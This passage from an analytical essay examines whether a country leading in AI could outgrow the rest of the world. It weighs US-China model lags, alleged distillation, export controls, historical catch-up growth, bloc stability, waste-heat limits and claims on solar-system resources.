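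The choice of test explains some of the spread. On a public mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the best American models scored between 97% and 100%, so their scores barely differed. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of its unpublished tests. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to ability.

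Gaps expressed as percentages are even less informative, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close if the remaining questions are the hard ones. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%.

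Even on a single test, the lag depends on how one defines it, because two models rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that one can compare the follower with the leader's next better model, its next worse one, or, as scaling01 prefers, a trend line through all the leader's models. Raschka's method uses a model that is equal or better, which tends to make the lag look shorter.

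The American lead over China in AI narrowed a great deal before 2025 and has shown no clear trend since. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, tracks the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. It was 5 points in a later comparison between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the last three gaps correspond to roughly three, eight and four months.

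Single releases have prompted much stronger claims. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Raschka later put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out.

All these figures leave out models that companies haven't released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi looked less than two months behind, but Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, so the commenter thinks the true gap is about six months. This is one person's guess, and it assumes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

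CAISI's results suggest that the difference could be important. On a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. A company can use a private model for its own research long before customers see it, so the private lag is the relevant one for the software feedback loop. The public lag matters more for the wider economy's output, because factories and offices can't use a model that isn't for sale.

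### How much of the catching up is copying

The best-known case of imitation took 130 days. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and an account of how it had trained the model. Raschka also gives a lag of 130 days for R1.

Training on a rival's outputs is faster still, and companies now do it on a large scale. SCSP's report cites allegations by Anthropic that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models at least 44.8 million requests. Anthropic attributes over 28.8 million of these requests, or about 640,000 a day between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba. When Anthropic released a new model, another of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic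 to that model within 24 hours. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Moonshot and DeepSeek built the Chinese models that most alarmed American observers, but according to the same allegations, Moonshot made 3.4 million requests and DeepSeek only 150,000. These counts are lower bounds and cover different periods, so the comparison is crude, but it doesn't suggest that the company that copies most gets the best model. Most of the narrowing on Epoch's index also happened before the Alibaba campaign began. SCSP itself says that benchmarks can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering.

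Theft and leaks are rarer, at least among publicly known cases. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on an internet forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead in models is largely illusory as long as a rival could steal the weights, and that AI companies aren't on track to secure them against a determined state.

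Parrack's estimates also give a rough check on how much copying matters. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company would then do in just over six months what takes the Chinese company a year, so if each relied only on its own research, the lag would grow by almost six months every year. Measured lags haven't grown like that. Either Chinese researchers get more out of each chip, or published methods, copying and returning staff make up most of the difference.

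tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way. Some come from China's own chips, talent and data. Others derive from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training tasks and the use of American models in research. They are interested in what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the distinction matters just as much if the leader speeds up and closes its doors. A follower that depends heavily on the leader's models would then fall behind faster than today's lag suggests. One that mostly does its own research would hardly notice.

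### How far use has spread

Output depends on who uses AI as well as on who invents it, and the inventors aren't far ahead in using it. Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore, neither of which builds the leading models. These figures count anyone who used it at all, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs agents all day.

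Europe lags more clearly in developing AI than in using it. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, find that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They describe European adoption as mixed and probably somewhat behind that of the United States.

Open-weight models limit how far behind any country's users need to be. A German manufacturer can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it without permission from the US or Chinese government, which puts it about three months behind the best public model. But a model with a high benchmark score isn't necessarily useful at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent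 tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, the lag in commercially useful open models was much longer than four months in early 2025 and has shrunk since.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It relaxed the rules somewhat in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, licences for chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. Newer and faster chips remained off limits. A rule that would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models never took effect because the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

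AI companies themselves also restrict access to their models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. It also limits what customers may do with Fable in frontier AI research. SCSP describes how customers get around such rules through "transfer stations", which relay requests to an American model and hide their origin.

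The controls have probably kept China short of computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. They estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls restrict the equipment it most needs to expand. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It will probably remain far behind until at least 2028. The shortage is in chips, since China has plenty of electricity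 for such sites.

Controls may instead have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the research company IDC for data-centre chips in the first half of 2026. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts domestic suppliers' combined share of the Chinese market at more than half. According to the German broadcaster DW, a shortage of the best chips also led Chinese companies to concentrate on "good enough" open models, which are cheap to run and have spread widely.

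These readings are compatible because market share and computing power are different measures. Huawei can take most of a market where Nvidia can't sell its best products and still supply much less computing power than China would otherwise have bought. As Li's title says, Nvidia also still dominates the training of the most advanced models. So far, the evidence that the hardware gap has widened is much stronger than the evidence that substitutes have closed it.

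The effect of chip export controls on Chinese models is far less clear. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware, but we can't observe how they would have done without the controls. Controls might matter more later. While people do most AI research, a shortage of chips mainly limits experiments. Once AI does the research, chips will also determine how many AI systems a country can run as researchers and as workers in the rest of its economy.

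Whether the controls help the leader could then depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrived before 2030, China would enter the industrial explosion with far fewer chips than the United States. If it arrived in the late 2030s, the industry that the controls encouraged might allow China to grow without American suppliers. To stay ahead for decades, a leader would have to keep restricting access to whatever became the next bottleneck.

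### How long economies have taken to catch up

Countries have always taken much longer to match a rival's industry than to match its AI models. Japan, South Korea and China are the most successful large cases of catch-up growth since 1950. The figures below use the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which adjust for purchasing power. China's official statistics show faster growth, at almost 10% a year.

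| Country | Period | Average yearly growth in GDP | Income per person relative to the US, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950 to 1973 | 9% | 20% to 69% |
| South Korea | 1960 to 2008 | 7% | 11% to 63% |
| China | 1978 to 2008 | 8% | 5% to 22% |

Japan's income per person rose from a fifth of the American level to two-thirds in a little over two decades, while South Korea took almost five decades to make a similar gain. Neither has fully caught up. Both had access to foreign technology for most of this time, and both saved and invested heavily, so their speed shows roughly what a determined follower could do when it also had to train workers and build everything with human labour.

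They were also chasing a leader that grew slowly. American GDP rose by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973, and Japan's grew about five percentage points faster. A country growing at Japan's rate would fall further behind a leader whose economy doubled every year. But catching up was slow mostly because it took time to educate people and accumulate capital, and an automated economy could do both faster.

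China might already lead in physical industry. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, the United States is ahead in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment, but China is ahead in robots. The leader in AI could therefore be a few months ahead in software and several years ahead in chips, but behind in robots. Whichever of these is scarcest would limit the pace of growth, so we can't predict when each country's industrial explosion would begin from the lag in models alone.

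### Lags and doubling times

The table applies the head-start formula to these lags, again for a leader that begins with 25% of world output.

| Lag | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026) | 28% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026) | 35% | 46% | 99% |
| 3 years (an illustrative lag in chips) | 73% | 96% | over 99.9% |

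If output doubled every year, rivals' current lags in AI would hardly change the balance of world output. If it doubled every month, a lag of eight months would be enough for the leader to produce nearly everything. At Binder's four to eight months per doubling, a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its rivals lagged by years, as they do in chips.

The lags measured in 2026 may be a poor guide to those after AGI. In 2026, American companies sell their best public models to almost anyone, Chinese companies give theirs away, and researchers publish many of their methods. Any of these practices could stop. A company whose AI was doing most of its research would have more reason to keep that AI private, which would prevent rivals from distilling it.

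Faster progress would also mean that each month of delay left rivals further behind. At the current rate, Epoch's index rises about 3.5 points in three months. If research ran ten times as fast and the lag stayed at three months, the gap would be about 35 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Kokotajlo expects something like this, whereas Davidson expects copying to accelerate along with invention. The record since 2023 can't settle their dispute, because AI did only a limited part of the research for either the leaders or their rivals.

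Theft could shorten the lag. A follower that stole the model's weights would match the leader's AI in a day, however long the leader had taken to build it. But the follower would still need enough chips to run the AI and enough factories to put it to work, which it couldn't copy over a network.

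## Whether any country or bloc would hold more than half of world output

If countries trade, Davidson's argument works only for a country or bloc that produces more than half of world output. No single country seems to have ever come close. The highest share at any of the eleven dates in Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* is about a third, which India had in year 0 and China had in 1820. Davidson still thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half, and he cites Britain as a precedent.

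### What Britain's rise implies

In the Forethought essay, Davidson writes that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The footnotes show that Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, not the American share, which would rise from 25% to an impossible 200%. The ratio is now 1 to 3, so it becomes 8 to 3, which gives the United States 8/11 of world output, or 73%. By the same method, China's ratio rises from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, which gives it 67%.

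Multiplying the ratio is reasonable, since a constant difference in growth rates multiplies the ratio, rather than the share, by the same factor each year. For a country as small as early modern Britain, the two are almost the same. The dates are a bigger problem, because Davidson's eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900 and the Industrial Revolution began only in the second half of the eighteenth century. Maddison puts Britain at 1.1% of world GDP in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870, its highest share in the table, before a fall to 8.3% by 1913. The next table applies Britain's rise over different periods to an American share of 25%.

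| Period | Rise in Britain's ratio to the rest of the world | Britain's growth differential | US share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.7-fold | 0.6 points a year | 74% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.4-fold | 0.7 points a year | 53% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8-fold | 1.2 points a year | 38% |

The middle row covers a period decades longer than the Industrial Revolution, yet the United States would end up with barely more than half of world output. China, starting from 20%, would reach 46%. The estimates for 1500 and 1700 are rough reconstructions, so the difference between 53% and 50% is not reliable. But the comfortable majority in Davidson's example depends on including two centuries of growth before steam power.

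AI could raise growth faster than steam did. If the leading country grew 21 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would rise eightfold within ten years. But that forecast depends on the reasons for expecting such a large gap, and Britain's example adds little support because its growth lead never stayed above about one point for long.

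Britain also had a much larger foreign market relative to its size than the United States has today. In 1700 the rest of the world's economy was more than 30 times the size of Britain's, while today it is only three times the size of the United States economy. Robin Hanson's post *Britain Was Too Small* quotes an estimate that British incomes rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, and would have risen by only 5% without access to foreign markets. If that is roughly right, Britain gained its share by trading with the rest of the world, which makes it a poor model for a leader that plans to cut trade to pull ahead.

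Hanson concludes that the Industrial Revolution happened to Western Europe as a whole, and that Britain gained little relative to its neighbours. Western Europe is also the better comparison for size, because its share of world GDP was 18% in 1500 and 22% in 1700, close to the American and Chinese shares today. Its share was 34% in both 1870 and 1913. So Western Europe industrialised first, starting from about the same share as the likely AI leaders have now, and never reached half of world output.

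Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together came to hold more than half of world output, with their share rising from 26% in 1820 to 55% in 1913. This took most of a century, and the group was never a bloc in Davidson's sense. By 1914 its largest European members were at war with one another.

Britain's lead didn't last, either. In 1870, when its share peaked, labour productivity was already 50% higher in American industry than in British industry, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*. By the First World War, American manufacturing workers were twice as productive as British ones.

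### The American share after 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War with its factories intact, while much of European and Japanese industry was in ruins. In Maddison's table, the American share of world output was 27% in 1950 and 22% in both 1973 and 1998. The table has no figure for 1945, when the share was presumably at its highest.

America's share of world output fell between 1950 and 1973. Its economy grew 2.4-fold, while Western Europe's grew 2.9-fold and Japan's 7.7-fold as they rebuilt and adopted American methods. The US government encouraged this with aid and access to the American market, because it wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. This is the nearest thing to a case of a country with a large technological lead choosing what to do about its share of world output, and the United States chose to let its share fall. A leader in AI that faced a hostile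 rival might also accept a smaller share in order to have prosperous allies.

The Cold War also offers a crude test of whether the larger of two blocs outgrows the smaller. In 1950, Western Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand produced 60% of world output, and the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe produced 13%. Trade between the two blocs was limited. If growth rates had been proportional to output, the Western bloc would have grown more than four times as fast as the Soviet bloc. Instead they grew at about the same rate, and in 1973 their shares were 59% and 13%.

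The Soviet side later fell far behind, to 5% of world output in 1998, but central planning and political collapse explain that much better than size does. The Western group held a majority of world output for half a century and its share fell, so a majority has no effect by itself. This doesn't refute Davidson, who expects growth to depend on size only after machines can replace workers.

### Where each side would start

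Davidson considers a coalition of the United States and its allies a more likely route to half of world output. According to the essay, these countries already have more than 50% of world GDP. The shares in Forethought's footnote are about 25% for the United States, 15% for the EU, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. With the more recent EU share of 18%, the total is 53.5%. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little more.

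That is at market exchange rates, and the results are very different with other measures. In the table, "main allies" means the countries on Davidson's list, and the manufacturing figures are rough shares of value added at market exchange rates.

| Share of world total | United States | US with main allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 25% | 51% to 54% | 17% |
| GDP at purchasing power | 15% | about 36% | 20% |
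| Manufacturing | about 17% | about 40% | about 28% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 6% | at most 41% | 59% |
| AI computing power, May 2025 | 74% | about 80% | 15% |

China has fewer rich partners whose output could be added to its own. Adding Russia would raise its share of world output by only two to four percentage points on either measure of GDP. The BRICS group of emerging economies has around 40% of world output at purchasing power parity, but that includes India, which is China's rival and trades heavily with the West. Neither side therefore has a majority at purchasing power parity, and countries that belong to neither hold the deciding share.

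The robot figures are the most lopsided. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of them, according to federation figures reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and all other countries combined installed the remaining 41%. *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (李, 2026), which covers the same survey, gives nearly 38,500 for the United States and 36,200 for Japan. Installations in the EU fell by 11% (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026).

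This evidence has limits. Installations measure how fast a country is adding robots, and China's share of robots already at work is lower. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number in China at about 2 million, roughly two-fifths of the 5 million worldwide. Foreign companies supplied 45% of the robots that China installed in 2025, so a break with its trading partners would disrupt its supply. Today's industrial robots also mostly weld, lift and assemble along fixed paths. They indicate where automated manufacturing is growing, but they aren't the general-purpose machines that the industrial explosion would need.

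The United States alone has more than half of the world's AI computing power. The Council of Economic Advisers took the 74% in the table from Epoch AI, whose dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters by performance, so the exact figure is poorly supported. But Epoch AI's separate count by ownership also puts the American share above half, with five American companies owning 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some of that is in data centres abroad, where another government could seize it or cut off its electricity. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, also makes nearly all the leading chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

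The right measure of a country's starting share depends on what drives growth. If growth comes mainly from AI software improving itself, the relevant share is of computing power, and the United States already has more than half. If growth comes from factories building more factories, the relevant share is of factories, machinery and power stations. GDP is a misleading guide to that share, because much of American GDP is rent, legal fees and hospital care, which can't produce machine tools. Manufacturing value added is closer, but a cheap Chinese motor still adds less to it than an expensive American one of the same quality. Binder prefers energy production as a single measure of an economy's size. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). Davidson concedes that China might pass half of world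 output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

To go from 25% of world output to half, the United States would need 1.6 more doublings than the rest of the world. To reach half of world manufacturing, it would need 2.3 extra doublings from its 17% share, while China would need 1.4 from its 28%. If an automated economy doubles about once a year, these numbers are also the head starts, in years, that each country would need. Measured lags between American and Chinese AI models are shorter, at two to eight months.

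The one-time tenfold gain from AI-directed labour could take the United States past half of world manufacturing much sooner. This looks like the most plausible way for a single country to pass half, though the leader would have to decouple before other countries made the same gain.

### Whether a bloc would hold together

If no single country reaches half of world output, the argument depends on a bloc, but a bloc could itself split. Davidson illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form such a group in the first place.

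The outcome of the example is less obvious if everyone thinks several steps ahead. Two equal members are safe from each other because neither is a majority. In a group of three, two can exclude the third. A group of four is safe because excluding one member would take the other three, and one of those three would refuse, knowing that he would be next. By the same reasoning, the safe group sizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. A group of 51 isn't safe, because 32 of its members could exclude the other 19 and stop there. A group of 64 is safe, so 100 far-sighted people might still exclude 36 members. On these assumptions, the splitting problem makes the winning group larger than a bare majority but doesn't prevent the first exclusion.

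Countries' economies differ greatly in size, which makes things worse for the smaller allies. In Davidson's list, the United States has 25 of the bloc's 50.5 points, so it would need only Australia's 1.5 to form a majority within the bloc and drop the other allies. The two sides would diverge slowly at first, because 26.5 against 24 is a narrow lead. Under the hyperbolic equation, the American side would have to grow about 77-fold before it had 90% of their combined output. The others would have time to respond, but the countries that might have helped them would by then be economically insignificant.

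Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of splitting might not stop a bloc from forming:

- Its members might simply accept the risk, much as people who stage coups accept that someone may later overthrow them.
- A shared ideology such as democracy could unite them, and no smaller group might find a cause strong enough to justify a second exclusion.
- AI might let them make binding commitments not to split.
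- If the leader is one country, its government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

Davidson finds the second and fourth most convincing. The fourth is sound, but it helps only a country that already has more than half of world output by itself. A LessWrong commenter on the essay questions even that, asking why a small elite would keep supporting the rest of their country if AGI made them enormously rich, and what power a government that depends on a relatively poor population would have to make them.

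Ideological ties seem weaker now than when the essay appeared. Negele and colleagues describe transatlantic relations as strained by disputes over trade, security and technology, and stress how much Europe depends on the United States for defence, energy and digital infrastructure. European governments that already worry about this dependence would have to trust Washington with far more. The 1913 group had close cultural and commercial ties, but these didn't hold it together.

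Binding commitments are the most speculative of the four, since the essay doesn't explain how AI would enforce one on a government with its own army and chip factories. Mutual dependence might protect allies better. As long as the bloc's lithography machines come from the Netherlands and its chips from Taiwan, the United States can't drop either supplier without stalling its own growth. That protection would fade as American AI learned to make the machines and chips at home, so allies who wanted to keep it would have reason to limit what they taught that AI.

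Pax Silica is something like the beginnings of a bloc. The Council of Economic Advisers describes it as an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, which makes chip equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. But the agreement is about supplies, and to outgrow the rest of the world its members would have to stop most trade with China, one of the largest trading partners of nearly all of them.

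### What the excluded countries could do

The excluded countries would have strong reasons to trade with one another. If they all did, they would together be larger than the United States and its main allies on several of the measures above. At purchasing power parity, the allies would have 36% of world output and everyone else 64%. Given equal technology, the excluded countries would then outgrow the allies. To overcome this, the allies would need a head start worth 0.83 doublings, or about ten months at one doubling a year, and they would have to make good use of their lead in computing power before it shrank.

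The excluded side would also have some leverage from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China needs Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia depends on critical minerals from China, and that both governments now use such dependencies against each other. Even a bloc with 54% of world GDP would have a hard time building chips without minerals such as gallium.

The excluded countries are much less certain to act together. India has fought a border war with China and might not want to depend on it for AI. Each country would also do better by joining the leading bloc than by holding out against it. If a rival bloc were about to form, the leaders could offer membership to a few large holdouts, such as India, Brazil or Indonesia.

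But this pull also works against outgrowing the rest of the world. If growth depends on a bloc's size, every undecided country wants to join the larger one, and existing members gain from admitting any country that adds to it. The bloc could reach 90% of world output mostly by recruiting the countries that produce it, while the United States still had only about a quarter.

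## Whether an output lead would last once growth slows

A country that reached 90% of world output might not stay there. The hyperbolic equation has no upper limit, but a real economy would eventually run out of new technology to discover, or of energy and land. The leader would reach these limits first and stop growing. Its followers would keep growing and gain on it until they reached the limits too. In the Forethought essay, Davidson accepts that this would make even a very large lead temporary.

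Coefficient Giving compares economies to riders in the Tour de France, who spread out on a descent because those in front speed up first. By the same logic, the gap closes again when the road flattens, because the riders in front slow down first.

A temporary lead could still last for decades. In the earlier two-country example, the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1. Suppose growth stops at an output of 2,000. The leader gets there after 33 years, when the follower's output is still about 2. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, it needs another 33 years to reach the same level. The leader is more than a hundred times as large for the first 30 of those years, and the follower catches up in the last three or so. Copying the leader would let it catch up sooner. If both economies instead grow at the same constant rate, a leader with a three-year head start keeps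 its lead for only three years after it stops growing.

### How far output could grow on Earth

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million, or 8,600 times as much. No economy could collect all of it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considers harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight, which on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures would let energy use grow about 430-fold or 860-fold. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach even the 3,000-fold limit in under 12 years.

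Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, estimate that 5% of Earth's sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. This assumes each robot uses 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses. Today's robots are less energy-efficient than people, but future ones could be more efficient. Forethought estimates that computer chips could eventually do about a million times as much work per unit of energy as they do now, so output could grow further than energy use.

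Heat might stop growth before sunlight runs out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from fossil fuels or nuclear fusion adds to what the Earth already receives from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming by setting the heat that leaves the planet equal to the heat that arrives:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

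T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat (about 288 kelvin), S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of that sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3). Q is the waste heat per square metre. It is now 0.04 watts, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from greenhouse gases. The formula gives these results.

| Rise in world energy use | Warming from waste heat |
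|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.2 °C |
| 1,000-fold | 11 °C |
| 3,000-fold | 31 °C |

Solar panels add less heat than fusion because they warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight it would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's reasoning, panels that reflect 10% of the light and turn the rest into electricity would add about a fifth as much heat as fusion for the same energy. Panels that convert only a quarter of what they absorb would lose most of that advantage.

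A leader could open a hundredfold gap before reaching these limits in some cases but not in others. Under the hyperbolic equation, the US economy would have to grow about 190-fold to become a hundred times the size of China's, producing nearly 50 times current world output. If energy use rose in proportion to output and none of it was solar, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C. On the same assumptions, a bloc that started with 60% of world output could reach 99% with about 1.4 °C of warming. One that started with 51% would have to produce more than 1,200 times today's world output to get there, causing about 14 °C of warming. Without large gains in energy efficiency, a bloc with a bare majority would probably reach the limits before it outgrew everyone else.

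These limits apply to the whole planet, and no country owns more than a small part of it. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface and so receives about 2% of its sunlight. If every country eventually had the same technology and energy limited output, each country's share of world output would depend on how much territory it could use and how much heat it could release. A leader could then end up with a smaller share than it has today.

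Shulman points out that most of the Earth's natural resources are in international waters. He suggests that if heat became the limit on growth, governments might have to divide up the right to release it, as they might with carbon emissions. Quotas based on population would give the United States about 4% and China about 17%, while basing them on past output would preserve much of the leader's advantage.

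### Taking the resources of the solar system

A leader might keep its lead by claiming unowned resources before other countries catch up. Davidson calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument. The high seas are one such resource, but the largest by far is the sunlight that misses the Earth. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, enough for an economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth to double another 31 times. Davidson assumes that raw materials wouldn't run short first.

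To make its lead permanent, the leader would need only a share of the solar system's resources equal to its share of world output. If it had 90% of output and took 90% of the resources, its followers might later match its technology but would have only the other 10% to use it on. Holding territory on Earth wouldn't help them, since even the whole planet would give them less than a billionth of the solar system's energy.

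Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Russia as a precedent for a lasting lead. Russia expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. The case shows that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it. But Russia has the largest territory of any country and only a few per cent of world output, because people and technology have mattered more than land. The argument that resources would preserve an output lead therefore depends on a future in which everyone has the best technology and only resources are scarce.

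Taking a proportionate share of the solar system wouldn't help a country outgrow the world. A leader with 60% of world output would take 60% of the solar system and remain at 60%. Davidson expects rivals to resist a larger claim, because they could foresee that it would leave them at the leader's mercy. But he thinks the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty, or might gain an advantage just by being first. He doesn't try to settle the question.

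The value of being first depends on how quickly industry in space could copy itself. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company or country that mines asteroids and turns the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which power more mining. In the post's estimates, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in four years. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up, and would need enough rockets to launch all the equipment.

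That growth means doubling about every eight months. Suppose two sides invest in proportion to their output, 60% and 40%, and both keep doubling at that pace until they have used all the sunlight. If they start together, the leader ends up with 60% of it. A head start of one year gives the leader 81%, two years 92% and four years 99%. The follower can't then catch up, because the leader already holds the sunlight the follower would need.

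These figures are very uncertain. The post says a full set of collectors around the Sun would take 20 to 60 years to build, a range its author calls a subjective opinion. One commenter notes that most of the technology doesn't exist, and compares the gap between today's plans and a self-copying factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern gigafactory. Another argues that any country with such machines would know how much it would lose by waiting a year, and wouldn't wait that long. If so, head starts might last only months, and the leader's share would stay much closer to 60%.

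Launch capacity would matter most at the beginning, since self-copying industry in space needs only a first set of machines from Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith write that SpaceX and Blue Origin, where one of them works, have built the largest rockets in history. These rockets give the United States an early advantage, though a rival with an automated economy could build rockets quickly too.

The leader could also try to stop others from following it into space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether it could fill low orbits with debris that would destroy other countries' rockets. *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the article, adds that better shielding could make rockets much harder to destroy, though the added weight would be large but manageable. The summary leaves open whether there are better ways to stop launches,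 such as the methods armed forces probably study for shooting down missiles soon after launch.

Being first might not be enough to keep the sunlight either. The Effective Altruism Forum post points out that a latecomer could build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the first mover's. The two sides might then race inwards until the heat destroyed their equipment, and the side with the better design would win.

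In a comment on the post, Davidson guesses that Earth has enough room for growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage before expanding into space. Space would then matter mainly for making that advantage last.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty also lets every country explore and use space, and governments disagree about what this allows them to keep.

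A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract from an asteroid. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles signed by the United States and dozens of other countries, state that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. Critics reply that a right to remove everything valuable from an asteroid amounts to owning it. The Effective Altruism Forum post claims that seizing the Sun's energy in this way would be legal today, partly because few people objected when Japanese and American spacecraft brought back pieces of asteroids. But those samples weighed well under a kilogram in total, so they are a weak precedent for taking most of the solar system. Since the Outer Space Treaty also bans appropriation by use, collectors that filled the best orbits might break it even if nobody claimed to own those orbits.

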